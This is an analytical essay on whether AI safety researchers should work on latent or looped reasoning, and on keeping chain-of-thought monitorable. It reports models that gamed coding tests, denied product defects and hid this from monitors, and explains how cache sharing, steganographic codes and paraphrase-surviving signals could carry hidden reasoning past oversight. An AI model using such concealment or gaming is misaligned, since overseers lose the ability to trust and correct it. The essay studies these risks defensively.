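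The open work also gave outsiders looped models to examine. A few hours after the news broke, Pachocki said that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* used features of published recurrent-depth models to raise a specific doubt about this claim. Someone who had never seen a looped model might have had no basis for questioning it.

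A transformer stores intermediate results for each token in a cache, which later tokens consult through attention. Normally a layer reads only the entries that belong to its own level, which is why late results have to pass through the text to reach early layers. Geiping and colleagues, however, tried to save memory by letting different loops share places in the cache. Take a model that loops 32 times per token and has 16 places:

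1. While the model works on one token, its 17th loop overwrites the entry from its 1st.
2. When the model starts the next token, its 1st loop reads that place and finds the result of the earlier token's 17th loop.
3. The model can build on that result for another 16 loops and leave it in the cache for the token after.

Each token can add about 16 loops to a chain of reasoning that never passes through the text. After 1,000 tokens the chain could be about 16,000 loops long, even though the model never ran more than 32 loops for any one token. The written words could be arbitrary filler. A low limit on loops per token therefore keeps hidden depth small only if the model doesn't share its cache in this way. Outsiders now know to ask whether Astra does this and whether Pachocki's figure would count such a chain, but they don't know the answers.

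The weakness of the early-warning argument is that publication may have helped bring about the event it warned of. *Astra is hard to monitor* cites reporting by The Information that Astra's technique draws at least partly on a published paper, and Korbak and colleagues' warning cited work on a similar technique. If the reporting is right, the openness that gave critics more than a year to prepare also helped OpenAI, though its engineers might have developed the method on their own.

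The warning was also incomplete, because published research showed what was possible but not what OpenAI had built, which outsiders learned from a leak. Redwood Research has proposed that companies report how much they are investing in less monitorable architectures and how they plan to trade performance against monitorability. This would require companies to reveal some intellectual property, either voluntarily or because a government made them. If the proposal worked, it would give earlier and more specific warning than an academic paper could, without anyone publishing a new method.

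For now, the value of early warning supports publishing a first demonstration and a clear account of how information moves through the model. The doubt about cache sharing depended on that kind of detail, not on the settings that fixed Geiping and colleagues' failed training runs. Later papers that make a known method slightly more accurate add little warning. A success at much larger scale would add more, but it would also make investment more tempting.

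### What builders know, and whom they convince

Engineers can easily dismiss critics who misdescribe their model. Pachocki complained of "confused reporting" about Astra, and Micah Carroll, also at OpenAI, said it would be "incredibly stupid" if a false belief that the company used neuralese led to a race to abandon monitorability. Supporters of open work can argue that critics who had built latent reasoners would make fewer such mistakes and be taken more seriously.

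The Astra episode supports the first part of this. Before OpenAI had clarified anything, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that the architecture might be the worst development for AI safety so far, though he noted that the amount of hidden reasoning seemed limited. A commentator called xuan thought people were overreacting, writing that looped transformers had been known for years and leave the chain of thought in place. Xuan also doubted that Astra ran anything like 100 passes' worth of computation per token, because models with so many loops are hard to train. Pachocki's statement was consistent with that guess. Raschka, who writes about how such models work, argued that making an ordinary model larger would reduce its visible reasoning in the same way.

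The evidence that first-hand knowledge also persuades developers is weaker. Tomek Korbak, the first author of the 2025 paper, now works at OpenAI, where he has been investigating why Astra has more control over its written reasoning than earlier models. He has said he would love frontier companies to commit never to train an unmonitorable model at that scale. He is well placed to be heard, but he is known for work on monitoring, not for building latent reasoners.

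Some researchers who build latent-reasoning models also work on safety. TWIML AI's profile *Jonas Geiping* describes the recurrent-depth paper's lead author as the head of a research group for "safety & efficiency-aligned learning" who studies model efficiency and attacks on models.

Researchers' comments on the safety of latent reasoning range from concern to reassurance. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* says that it raises "new safety and interpretability concerns" as models grow and begin to act as agents. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* describes the methods as "trading a readable reasoning chain for efficiency". *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026), which studied models of up to 8 billion parameters, claims evidence that latent vectors are "not opaque artifacts" but meaningful steps that people can steer. Steering them also improved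 the models' performance. These three papers analyse latent reasoning, while Geiping and colleagues built a new latent reasoner and ended their paper with enthusiasm for models that need not put their reasoning into words. Such remarks show that researchers know latent reasoning sacrifices a readable reasoning chain, but in them researchers don't weigh that loss against the benefits of publishing.

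A safety researcher can gain most of this understanding by rebuilding a public method at small scale, without inventing a better one. Private work does little for the researcher's reputation, but a published test of a monitor would show the same expertise without revealing a training recipe. First-hand experience also has a drawback, because people who have spent years on a method have a stake in believing it is safe.

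### Whether readable reasoning deserves protection

The arguments so far are compatible with wanting companies to keep the chain of thought. A more radical one is that written reasoning will deteriorate anyway and that latent reasoning might be the safer of the two. The fullest version appears in *Latent reasoning models might be a good thing?*, whose writer put the chance that the main point is false at about 80%. It goes as follows:

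1. A model uses the same weights to write its reasoning and its answer. Training the answer therefore changes the reasoning too, even if the developer never scores the reasoning directly.
2. Developers will train very powerful models so heavily that their written reasoning will probably turn into a private language, spread over many tokens that all influence one another.
3. Latent vectors already look very different from answer tokens, so training on answers should distort them less.
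4. A latent vector can hold a thought that would otherwise take a whole sentence, and a good decoder may find one dense vector easier to read than several tokens of private language.
5. Of two equally capable models, the latent reasoner would then be safer.

*Latent reasoning oracles research notes* adds that a model can fake a written chain of thought because it can predict how readers will interpret the words. Vectors have no publicly understood meaning, so they would be harder to fake. The writer still leans towards thinking latent reasoning is worse.

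There is some evidence that written reasoning is becoming less reliable. OpenAI tests whether its models can follow instructions about how to write their reasoning, because a model that can control this text might also use it to mislead a monitor. On chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Korbak reported that Astra's control grew during reinforcement learning. That would fit the first step of the argument, but OpenAI attributes the loss of monitorability to greater intelligence and denies that it trained directly on the reasoning.

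The third and fourth steps are weaker. A Coconut-style model also uses one set of weights for thinking and answering, as *Latent reasoning models might be a good thing?* acknowledges, so training on answers could distort its vectors too. The post suggests giving the two jobs partly separate weights, but a developer could do that for a model that reasons in text. The post identifies the claim about dense vectors as the weakest part of the argument, since a vector that mixes many ideas may be harder to read than a sentence. A commenter doubted that the vectors compress whole thoughts at all.

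In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker shares Korbak and colleagues' view of hard tasks and adds that studies exaggerate the problem of misleading reasoning by testing models on tasks they could do without writing anything down. This is a good answer to the claim that written reasoning is mostly for show today, but a weaker answer to the second step, because a model that has to write out its reasoning could still come to do so in a private language.

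A team could test the argument fairly directly by training a text reasoner and a latent reasoner to the same level of ability, giving both the same training on their answers, and comparing how much worse each one's monitor became. The possibility that latent reasoning is safer justifies building models for that experiment and publishing the results, whatever they are, but not putting latent reasoners into products, because its own proponent puts the odds at one in five.

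### Dropping a safeguard before its replacement works

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI reached a similar view of written reasoning, though he didn't claim that latent reasoning is safer. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes his response to the news about Astra, in which he called the interpretation of chains of thought "so fragile as to be an unacceptable backstop for long-term AI safety". He thought the effort to preserve it had been worthwhile, but he rejected the principle that models' reasoning must stay legible to humans and said that any strategy built on that principle would eventually fail.

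Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that the eventual failure of a useful safeguard is no reason to break it early when nothing can replace it. *What is neuralese?* makes the same point with an analogy. An employer filling a high-stakes job can interview the candidates or wait for a research team that may one day read intentions from brain scans. Interviews are imperfect, but nobody would give them up for scans that don't yet work, and even working scans would be better used alongside interviews. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly advises companies to count the harm to monitoring as a significant disadvantage of latent architectures until methods for reading a model's internals give comparable insight.

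Achiam was not persuaded and objected to coordinating everyone around a technique so brittle, which he called "fundamentally unsound" as a basis for safety. Shavit answered that a whole body of research, much of it from OpenAI, measures how far people can rely on the technique. Still, Achiam's worry has some basis in OpenAI's own position. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that the company depends on reading chains of thought while admitting that the method is becoming less effective, and that it has no promising backup. If a safeguard works well enough to discourage people from building its successor, keeping it has a drawback that Shavit's reply doesn't address.

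People also disagree about how long developers will need to rely on monitoring a model's text. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon predicted that within a year, monitors based on a model's internals would match or beat those that read its text. Greenblatt doubted that strong internals-based monitors would exist that soon, and warned that they might overtake text monitors only because the text had become nearly worthless.

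Shavit's reply seems right about deployment. A company that gives up readable reasoning before it has a tested substitute loses protection at once, even if Achiam is right that the protection will fail later. But the reply is a weak objection to research on the substitute, which researchers have to test on models whose text reveals little. A team can build such models in a laboratory while companies keep reading their products' reasoning. Publishing how to make these models more capable is harder to defend, because companies would be more tempted to give up readable reasoning early. Achiam himself said in the same statement that disclosing technical methods for frontier models speeds the spread of their capabilities, and that only an extraordinary public interest could justify it.

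## The case for working on readable reasoning instead

A researcher can also avoid latent methods and try to make reasoning in text so capable and cheap that companies have little reason to replace it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) calls on people across the industry to preserve monitorable chains of thought for as long as possible. Researchers can publish this work in full, because a company that copies it makes its own models easier to oversee. The plan fails if readable reasoning costs far more than latent reasoning, or if the text stays fluent but no longer shows what the model is doing.

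### Capping the depth between readable tokens

A developer can limit how much a model computes before it must write something readable. Calculations by Brown-Cohen and colleagues for Google's Gemma 3 models suggest that models could still gain parameters under such a limit. Their upper bound on this computation, called opaque serial depth, rises from 4,490 steps for the 1-billion-parameter model to 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter one, an increase of only about 2.6 times for 27 times as many parameters.

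A cap also needs a rule for what counts as readable. Under the rule in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, a point in the computation counts only if it meets three conditions:

- The model first learned to produce human-understandable material there, such as text, code or images.
- The developer has not since added outputs without an established meaning, such as Coconut's vectors.
- The developer has not changed the model so that it treats the tokens as a code for some other kind of data.

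The resulting measure, NLS depth, counts the longest run of steps between such points. For a standard transformer it is roughly

NLS depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

where L is the number of layers, d the length of each vector, S the number of tokens in the text, and the half-brackets mean rounding up. Take a model with 100 layers, vectors of 16,384 numbers and a text of 1,048,576 tokens. The bracket comes to 56 + 20 + 17 = 93, so the depth is about 9,300. Doubling the length of the text adds only 100. Running all the layers twice gives 18,600, and replacing the written reasoning with 1,000 latent steps gives 9.3 million.

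No open-weight model that reasons in text has an NLS depth above 17,000. A cap at that level would allow the first model, narrowly exclude the one that runs its 100 layers twice, and exclude the latent reasoner, whose depth is more than 500 times the cap. It would also allow a model that runs 50 layers twice, which has the same depth as one that runs 100 layers once. Developers can calculate a model's depth before training, when the design is still easy to change.

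Because the measure is calculated in advance, it can't reflect how training changes the text. A chain of thought that has turned into gibberish still counts as readable, which the paper accepts deliberately. A cap keeps the model needing to write down some of its reasoning, but it doesn't ensure that the writing is clear or honest. The count can also be misleading. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gets a high figure because it does some very small calculations in a long sequence, which the paper treats as a flaw in the definition. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) adds that AI agents could share parts of their caches and so communicate in vectors, with only a small increase in depth.

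A cap at today's level also leaves today's hidden computation in place. *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* proposes reducing it by teaching a model to stop partway through its layers on easily predicted tokens, which should lead it to write out more of its reasoning. But hard-to-predict tokens would still get the full depth, and a model might do its most important planning on those tokens.

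### Keeping graders away from the reasoning

Developers can also protect the reasoning text by choosing what they reward in training. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's work and training favours whatever scored well. If the grader sees only the final answer, the model gets no direct reward for reasoning that looks acceptable. OpenAI describes the chain of thought as a private space where the model isn't punished for what it writes. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026), Guan, Wang and colleagues say that the company aims to avoid strong optimisation pressure on the chain of thought. Similarly, the Frontier Model Forum doesn't recommend that companies publish internal chains of thought, since outside scrutiny might push them to clean up the text.

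The results so far are fairly encouraging. OpenAI measured monitorability during two of its large reinforcement-learning runs and found that it rose early and then changed little. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) also found gains during reinforcement learning, which it links to models settling into narrower, more predictable patterns of reasoning. But the gains were negligible when the training tasks were too hard, and training with longer contexts sometimes reduced them. Frontier developers have good reason to train on long, hard tasks, so they may benefit less.

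Even a grader that never sees the reasoning can influence it. If chains that openly consider cheating tend to end in answers that score poorly, training will favour chains that don't mention cheating. Training on answers can also change the reasoning because the same weights produce both. A stricter design, informally called the shoggoth and the face, uses one model to write the reasoning and another to turn it into an answer that people will like. This removes the influence through shared weights, but training still rewards the first model when its reasoning leads to a popular answer.

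### Paraphrasing between steps

Another approach is to have a second model paraphrase the chain of thought before the first model continues or answers. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) explains how this could keep the text readable. The developer leaves the paraphraser unchanged during training. If the reasoning model drifts into a private shorthand, the paraphraser garbles it and the answers get worse, so training favours text that the paraphraser can follow. Paraphrasing may also scramble a message hidden in the text's wording.

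However, the reasoning model could learn a code that survives the rewriting. The roadmap's remedy is to train without the paraphraser and add it only when the model is in use. If performance holds up, the model probably wasn't relying on a code. If performance drops, the developer can train with one paraphraser and deploy another that is as different as possible.

Even an imperfect paraphraser may limit how much a model can hide in its written reasoning. If paraphrasing let through 3 bits of hidden information per kilobyte of text, a 100-kilobyte chain of thought could carry 300 bits, or fewer than 40 typed characters. That is very little for a detailed plan, but plenty for a signal to start cheating. Paraphrasing also can't reveal thoughts that the model never wrote down.

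Developers also use paraphrasing to test whether a model's reasoning contains a hidden code. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) examines a version that Anthropic used on its model Claude Opus 4.6. Developers train one model on the original reasoning and another on a paraphrase, then compare their scores. Equal scores are supposed to show that the original model didn't depend on a hidden code, but they could also mean that the code survived the paraphrase. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (2026) offers some independent reassurance, because it found that models learn to hide a message in innocent-looking text more easily than they learn to reason in such text.

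### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the answer

All three approaches try to prevent damage. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, tried to repair it with an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the output. They measure this with conditional mutual information:

I(O; Z | X) = average of [log p(O | X, Z) − log p(O | X)]

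Here X is the prompt, Z the chain of thought and O the output. The quantity measures how much knowing the chain reduces uncertainty about the output once the prompt is known. For a question that a model answers "yes" half the time and "no" the other half, the chain carries one bit if the answer can always be predicted from it, and zero bits if the chain is the same for both answers.

To estimate it, Anwar and colleagues sample several chains and outputs for each prompt. They compare each output's probability after its own chain with its average probability after all the chains. Suppose there are four chains, and a one-token answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.2 after each of the others. The average is 0.35, so the reward is ln(0.8 / 0.35), about 0.83. If the answer had a probability of 0.8 after every chain, the reward would be zero. Training concentrates on the least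 informative three-quarters of chains, so that a model can't raise its score just by improving chains that are already informative.

A model could also raise the reward with a private code, such as starting every chain that leads to cheating with the same harmless word. Anwar and colleagues discourage this by penalizing the model for changing which outputs follow from a given chain, while still letting it change what it writes in the chain. The method needs no examples of bad behaviour and no monitor, so there is no particular monitor for the model to learn to evade.

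They tested it on three models whose reasoning had become less informative after other training. The first was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model that they had trained to write shorter chains of thought. A judge model scored each chain from 0 to 4 on how clear it was and whether it contained all the reasoning needed to reach the answer.

| Test | Score before shortening | Score after shortening | Lost score recovered | Token savings kept |
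|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 3.794 | 3.480 | 56.3% | 80.2% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 3.958 | 3.872 | 42.4% | 82.2% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 3.869 | 3.628 | 23.6% | 72.5% |

With a straight-line trade between the original and shortened models, the last two percentages would add up to 100. They add up to about 137 on science questions, so the extra training did better there than a simple compromise on length would have. On competition mathematics they add up to only 96. The original losses were also small, at most about a third of a point on a four-point scale.

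The other two models had learned to hide misbehaviour. One, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, wrote code to pass the tests it could see and often failed hidden ones. Under pressure from a monitor, it had learned not to reveal this in its reasoning. The other, a version of GPT-OSS-120B, played a customer-support agent and denied product defects. It had learned to disguise its reasoning after training on documents that described a monitor and a threat of shutdown. No grader had looked at its reasoning, so keeping graders away from the reasoning would not have prevented the problem.

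| Model and stage | Misbehaved | Correct code or honest disclosure | Misbehaviour detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, before repair | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Coding, after the full method | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| Coding, repaired without the penalty | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Support, before repair | 55.6% | 17.3% | 39.5% | not reported |
| Support, after the full method | 24.5% | 74.6% | 93.1% | not reported |

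Multiplying the rate of misbehaviour by the share that escaped detection gives a rough measure of the remaining danger. This measure fell from about 85% of attempts to 17% for the coding model, and from about 34% to 2% for the support model. Despite these large improvements, most of the coding model's remaining cheating escaped the monitor, and the support model denied defects far more often than before it read the documents, when it did so 0.7% of the time.

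Anwar and colleagues found that the coding model improved mainly by writing reasoning chains that led to correct code, rather than by continuing to cheat and admitting it. The better behaviour is welcome, but it makes the method less certain to expose a model that is strongly inclined to keep misbehaving.

The method also helped a model that nobody had deliberately degraded. On three sets of harmful requests, two monitors became 3 to 11 percentage points better at predicting from the reasoning whether the response would be unsafe. Anwar and colleagues have yet to show that the gains hold for stronger models with naturally occurring problems, or that they survive further training. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) reports improvements from three other training methods, one of which directly rewards the model when a monitor judges it correctly. Several methods therefore seem able to improve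 monitorability, though basing the reward on a monitor's verdict brings back the risk that the model learns to satisfy that monitor.

### Measuring monitorability and its price

Comparing these designs requires a common test. OpenAI's paper *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025) offers the broadest so far, with 13 evaluations spread over 24 environments. They work in three ways:

- In an intervention test, researchers change something, for example by adding a hint to the prompt, and ask whether a monitor can find the hint's influence in the reasoning.
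- In a process test, experts list the few possible routes to a solution, and the monitor has to tell which one the model took.
- In an outcome test, researchers can check some property of the output, such as whether the code cheats, and the monitor has to predict it.

The score, g-mean², is the share of true cases that the monitor flags multiplied by the share of innocent cases that it does not flag. A monitor that flags everything scores zero, and one that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.25. The score for Anwar and colleagues' coding model rose from about 0.01 (0.014 × 0.971) to about 0.36 (0.374 × 0.961). The version trained without the penalty scores higher, at about 0.44, but it leads to five times as many false alarms, so a company that has to investigate every alarm might reasonably prefer the version trained with it.

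Intervention tests have to correct for cases where the model would have given the same answer without the hint. Suppose it picks a certain wrong answer in 20% of runs without the hint and 50% with it. The hint adds 30 points, so it accounts for 30/50, or three-fifths, of those wrong answers in the runs with the hint. The metric uses this fraction so that the monitor isn't expected to attribute the rest to the hint. *Learning to Be Monitored* shows that, under certain assumptions, the detection rate calculated this way is an upper bound on the share of hint-caused cases the monitor catches. The paper adds a lower bound, and the two bounds sometimes lead to different conclusions about the same task.

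When a hint has no real effect, about half of the measured effects will still be positive by chance, and the original method also kept all of these. Guan and colleagues corrected this in April 2026 by using 60% of the runs to decide whether a problem shows a real effect and the other 40% to calculate the score. The correction removed one apparent loss of monitorability, on a test for deliberate underperformance, which had come from problems where the model was mostly just making mistakes. Small changes in these scores, in either direction, deserve some suspicion.

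OpenAI found that most frontier models of late 2025 were fairly monitorable, and that reading the chain of thought worked much better than watching only actions and answers. Longer reasoning made models easier to monitor. Asking a follow-up question, such as whether the model had done anything suspicious, also helped, mostly because of the reasoning the model wrote before replying to it. Monitoring worked very poorly on Scruples, a set of moral judgements that OpenAI used to look for reasoning about pleasing the user. GPT-6 Astra, a later and much stronger model, was less monitorable than its predecessors.

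To study the effect of model size, OpenAI trained models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of 100 and ran each with different amounts of reasoning. A small model that reasoned for longer could often match a large one that reasoned briefly, and its reasoning was easier to monitor. OpenAI uses the term "monitorability tax" for both the extra computing the small model needs and the ability a company gives up by not spending that computing on the larger model.

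OpenAI's announcement describes the loss of ability only as small, but we can use invented numbers to show how the two drawbacks relate. Running a model takes computation roughly proportional to its number of parameters times the number of tokens it writes.

| Choice | Parameters | Tokens written | Relative computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, brief reasoning | 100 billion | 2,000 | 200 |
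| Small model with equal ability | 25 billion | 12,000 | 300 |
| Large model, same budget as the small one | 100 billion | 3,000 | 300 |

The small model matches the first option but uses 50% more computation, so the tax in computation is 50%. If the third option solved two percentage points more problems than the small model, the tax in ability would be those two points. OpenAI doesn't count the time a user has to wait. The small model writes six times as many tokens as the first option, so even if it wrote them three times as fast, the user would wait twice as long.

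OpenAI trained each model only once and tested ability only in mathematics, science and coding, so the true size of the tax is uncertain. Its experiment also compares one text-based model with another, so it doesn't show how much more a readable model costs than a latent one of the same quality, which a company tempted by latent reasoning needs to know.

### Whether companies will keep paying

The best available figure for that comparison comes from SMELT, which estimated that looping saves 7 to 18% of training computation. If that is right, a company that refuses to loop needs about 8 to 22% more computation, a noticeable increase that a rich company could bear. For methods that replace the text altogether, nobody has shown a clear saving at equal quality on a frontier model.

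Companies may be unwilling to accept even a manageable monitorability tax unless their rivals accept it too. Delaney, Guest and Araujo describe this as a coordination problem in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*. All developers might be better off if they all kept their models monitorable, but each fears losing customers to a rival that doesn't. The size of the tax determines whether voluntary promises could be enough to keep developers from defecting, or whether that would require law or an international agreement. Technical work on readable reasoning makes each of these options easier because it reduces what a company can gain by defecting.

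Existing commitments leave companies a lot of room. The Frontier Model Forum's preference for architectures that need written reasoning applies only "all else equal", a condition rarely met under competition. OpenAI promises to report monitorability results for as long as monitoring remains an important part of its safety strategy. A company might accept the tax more willingly if it applied only where the stakes were high. It could run the smaller model that writes out more of its reasoning on tasks where an agent can do serious damage, and ask follow-up questions only when something looks wrong.

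Competition therefore seems likely to leave some readable reasoning in place as long as latent methods save only tens of percent, but a tenfold saving would be very hard to resist without enforceable rules. Delaney and colleagues appear to expect that this might happen, since they advise outside researchers to work on monitoring and controlling the next generation of architectures in case efforts to preserve the present ones fail. Individual researchers can sensibly specialise in readable reasoning, but it would be risky for the whole field to do so.

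### Text that reads well and misleads

More troublingly, the work could succeed on its own tests and leave people overconfident. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), Anwar, Bakker and colleagues showed that mutual information between reasoning and output is necessary but not sufficient for monitoring. The reasoning may contain the information in a form that the monitor can't extract, so a reader could find the text clear and still miss it.

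Checking that the reasoning reads clearly doesn't solve this either, because clear reasoning may have little effect on the answer. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar and colleagues tested for this by cutting each chain of thought off at different points and looking for any stretch that changed the probability of the final answer by more than 0.1. On GPQA-Diamond, only about 42% of GPT-OSS-120B's ordinary chains contained such a stretch. After the extra training, the figure was 43 to 46%, a difference well within the margin of error. The remaining chains weren't necessarily deceptive, because an answer can be nearly certain from the start or depend on many small steps. But a monitor that reads them can't assume that each sentence contributed to the answer.

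The risk that training will make matters worse probably depends on what it rewards. Rewarding text that looks honest to a reader trains a model to produce text that looks honest, whether or not it is. The mutual-information reward is safer in this respect because it depends on what the model goes on to do. Anwar and colleagues admit that no such objective can guarantee that a model won't learn to manipulate its reasoning. On GPQA, they found no meaningful increase in the model's ability to control its chain of thought after adjusting for the chain's length.

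A model that has learned to mislead might pass all of these tests, so researchers also need to try to produce one. Redwood Research suggests giving a model an ordinary task and a secret harmful one, and telling it to hide the harmful task from a monitor. Researchers would then improve the instructions, and later fine-tune the model to hide the task better, recording how often it succeeds at each stage. They could also train it to conceal one kind of misbehaviour and see whether it gets better at concealing others. A readable design that still let the monitor catch misbehaviour after these attempts would deserve much more trust than one that only had a high legibility score.

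### Designs that are partly latent

Researchers might hope to move some of a model's reasoning into vectors while keeping enough text for a monitor. Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma drafts a whole block of text and revises it repeatedly, instead of writing one token after another, and it passes both draft tokens and vectors from each revision to the next. How opaque the model is depends heavily on whether people can interpret what it passes on. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) compared its opaque serial depth with that of Gemma 4 26B A4B, the corresponding ordinary model, which has a depth of 21,235. DiffusionGemma's depth is 23,571 if people can interpret what passes between revisions, and 608,016, nearly 29 times the ordinary model's, if they can't.

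Readable tokens give less assurance in a design that also has a separate latent channel. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* discusses the full-bandwidth transformer, which writes ordinary tokens and also carries vectors forward from step to step. Even if the tokens meet every condition for readable text, the opaque serial depth is still very high, because a long chain of reasoning can run through the vectors without passing through the tokens.

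Such a hybrid could well make latent reasoning easier to adopt. The company can point to a chain of thought that looks normal and later move more of the reasoning into the vectors without a visible change. The readable part may also help train the latent part, as it did in SIM-CoT, which uses written steps to guide latent vectors. A researcher who wants to reduce demand for latent reasoning has little reason to build the second channel.

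The case is stronger for designs in which every long chain of computation still passes through text. Before calling a hybrid of text and latent vectors readable, its builders could delete or replace the written reasoning, leave the vectors unchanged, and measure how much performance falls. If the model does almost as well without its text, a monitor that reads the text is missing the reasoning the model relies on.

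## How much oversight latent reasoning removes, and whether it would be lost anyway

Avoiding latent-reasoning methods protects oversight only if those methods, rather than something else, would remove it. OpenAI's staff say reading their models' reasoning is becoming less effective mainly because the models are getting smarter. If they are right, researchers who avoid these methods give up what they could have learned about latent reasoners and preserve little oversight. But looping and Coconut-style reasoning remove very different amounts of readable text, so avoiding one may preserve more oversight than avoiding the other.

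### Counting layers between readable tokens

An ordinary transformer with 100 layers can compute through at most 100 layers in a row before it has to write a token. If it runs all its layers twice, the limit is 200. A Coconut-style version that feeds six latent thoughts back into itself before writing anything makes seven passes, one to produce the first thought and one for each of the six it feeds back, for a total of 700 layers.

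| Design | Layers in a row before a token | The same, when the model reasons ten times as long |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 100 | 100 |
| Same model, run twice per token | 200 | 200 |
| Coconut-style, six latent thoughts | 100 × (6 + 1) = 700 | 100 × (60 + 1) = 6,100 |

The stricter measures of opaque serial depth also count the small steps inside each layer, but they give almost the same ratios.

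The last column matters most for oversight. A fixed number of loops reduces a monitor's margin, while replacing text with vectors removes the limit that created the margin.

Suppose a harmful plan takes 1,000 layers of sequential computation. The ordinary model has to pass intermediate results through text at least nine times before it finishes. The model that runs twice has to do so at least four times, and the Coconut-style model at least once if it inserts six thoughts before every token. A real model would probably write much more, but the text need not reveal anything incriminating.

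### Pachocki's claim about Astra

According to OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", but the company has not disclosed how many layers GPT-4 had. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, supposes that it had 120 and that Astra has the equivalent of 180. If GPT-4 did have 120, Astra could have the equivalent of up to 240 and still fit Pachocki's description.

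Alexander explains the claim with a four-layer model that runs its middle two layers three times. The data pass through 1 + (2 × 3) + 1 = 8 layers, as they would in an ordinary eight-layer model, so the looped model is no harder to monitor than the ordinary one. Developers have been adding ordinary layers for years, from 48 in GPT-2 to 96 in GPT-3, and hardly anyone objected that this made the models harder to oversee. On this reading, Astra continues the trend toward deeper models by repeating layers instead of adding them.

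Alexander also asks why OpenAI doesn't loop the layers a million times. Part of his answer is that a repeated layer only applies the same knowledge again, whereas a new layer gives the model room to store more. He asked Fable, an Anthropic model, how much difference this makes. Fable's estimate was that doubling the depth with loops gains 0.03 of a model generation, while doubling the number of real layers gains about 0.25. A language model's guess is weak evidence, and the estimates varied widely by task. His argument about computation is stronger. Each extra loop uses computation that could have produced more written tokens, so for a fixed amount of computation there is a best number of loops per token. Alexander infers that OpenAI found it to be between two and four.

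Abandoning text altogether is also harder because models learn to reason in words partly by reading human reasoning, and no comparable body of human reasoning exists in vectors.

If Pachocki's figure is right, Alexander's argument is a good answer to the claim that Astra already reasons in neuralese. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project had called the first reports "very bad if true", but after Pachocki's statement he said the architecture seemed to increase opaque depth only slightly. Outsiders can't check the figure, though, and a model that shares its cache between loops could build longer hidden chains than you would expect from the number of layers per token.

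### Raising the number of loops later

The main reply to Alexander is that a company can deepen a looped model more easily than an ordinary one. To deepen an ordinary model, a developer has to train a new one with more layers, which is slow and expensive, and the depth is then fixed. With a looped model, a developer can do most of the training with few loops and raise the number afterwards, perhaps with a little extra training. In Geiping and colleagues' recurrent-depth model, going from 32 loops to 64 raises the depth from 132 layers to 260 without adding parameters.

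Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research warned that OpenAI would "have the option to massively increase the recurrence" if it pushed the technique further. His colleague Ryan Greenblatt was also more worried about the natural next steps than about Astra itself. Alex Mallen, another safety researcher, said companies would find it costly to go back to text once their agents had learned to communicate in vectors.

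Alexander's economic argument limits this worry but doesn't remove it. If extra loops bring little benefit, companies have little reason to add them, but the best number of loops depends on current training methods. A reliable way to train large models with a hundred loops would change what companies want to do, while a slightly more accurate two-loop model would hardly affect it. The first result would therefore be much more dangerous to publish.

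### OpenAI's study of November 2026

Depth gives only a limit on hidden reasoning. To find out what has been making real models harder to monitor, the researchers behind OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published on 10 November, looked at two proxies:

- No-CoT capability is how hard a task a model can solve without writing any chain of thought. A model that can do more in silence can also plan more in silence.
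- CoT controllability is how well a model can follow instructions about its reasoning text.

The work covered models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. It related four parts of a model's development to the proxies.

| Part of development | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The base model predicts text better | No-CoT reasoning improves |
| Architecture | Some changes of design | No-CoT reasoning improves |
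| Reinforcement learning | Training on rewarded tasks | CoT controllability can increase |
| Model-generated data | Training on text that models wrote | CoT controllability can increase |

Latent-reasoning research contributes to only one of these rows. A safety researcher who refuses to work on looping does not affect the other three, which developers would pursue anyway because they make models more useful.

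OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent, but calls the two proxies imperfect. The first, no-CoT capability, measures what a model can do without writing out its reasoning, but the model may still write it out when it can. The second is how much control a model has over its reasoning. Inc. Russia reports that in some of the tests, models with more control were no more successful at evading monitors.

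The effect of reinforcement learning looks especially unstable. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that current frontier models followed instructions about their reasoning between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time, on a test suite of more than 14,000 tasks. One task is to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in the reasoning. In an example from The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, GPT-5.2 was told to avoid the word "XOR", noted that it had used the word, and then used it four more times. Larger open-weight models had more control over their reasoning, but reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers cut control by more than a factor of ten.

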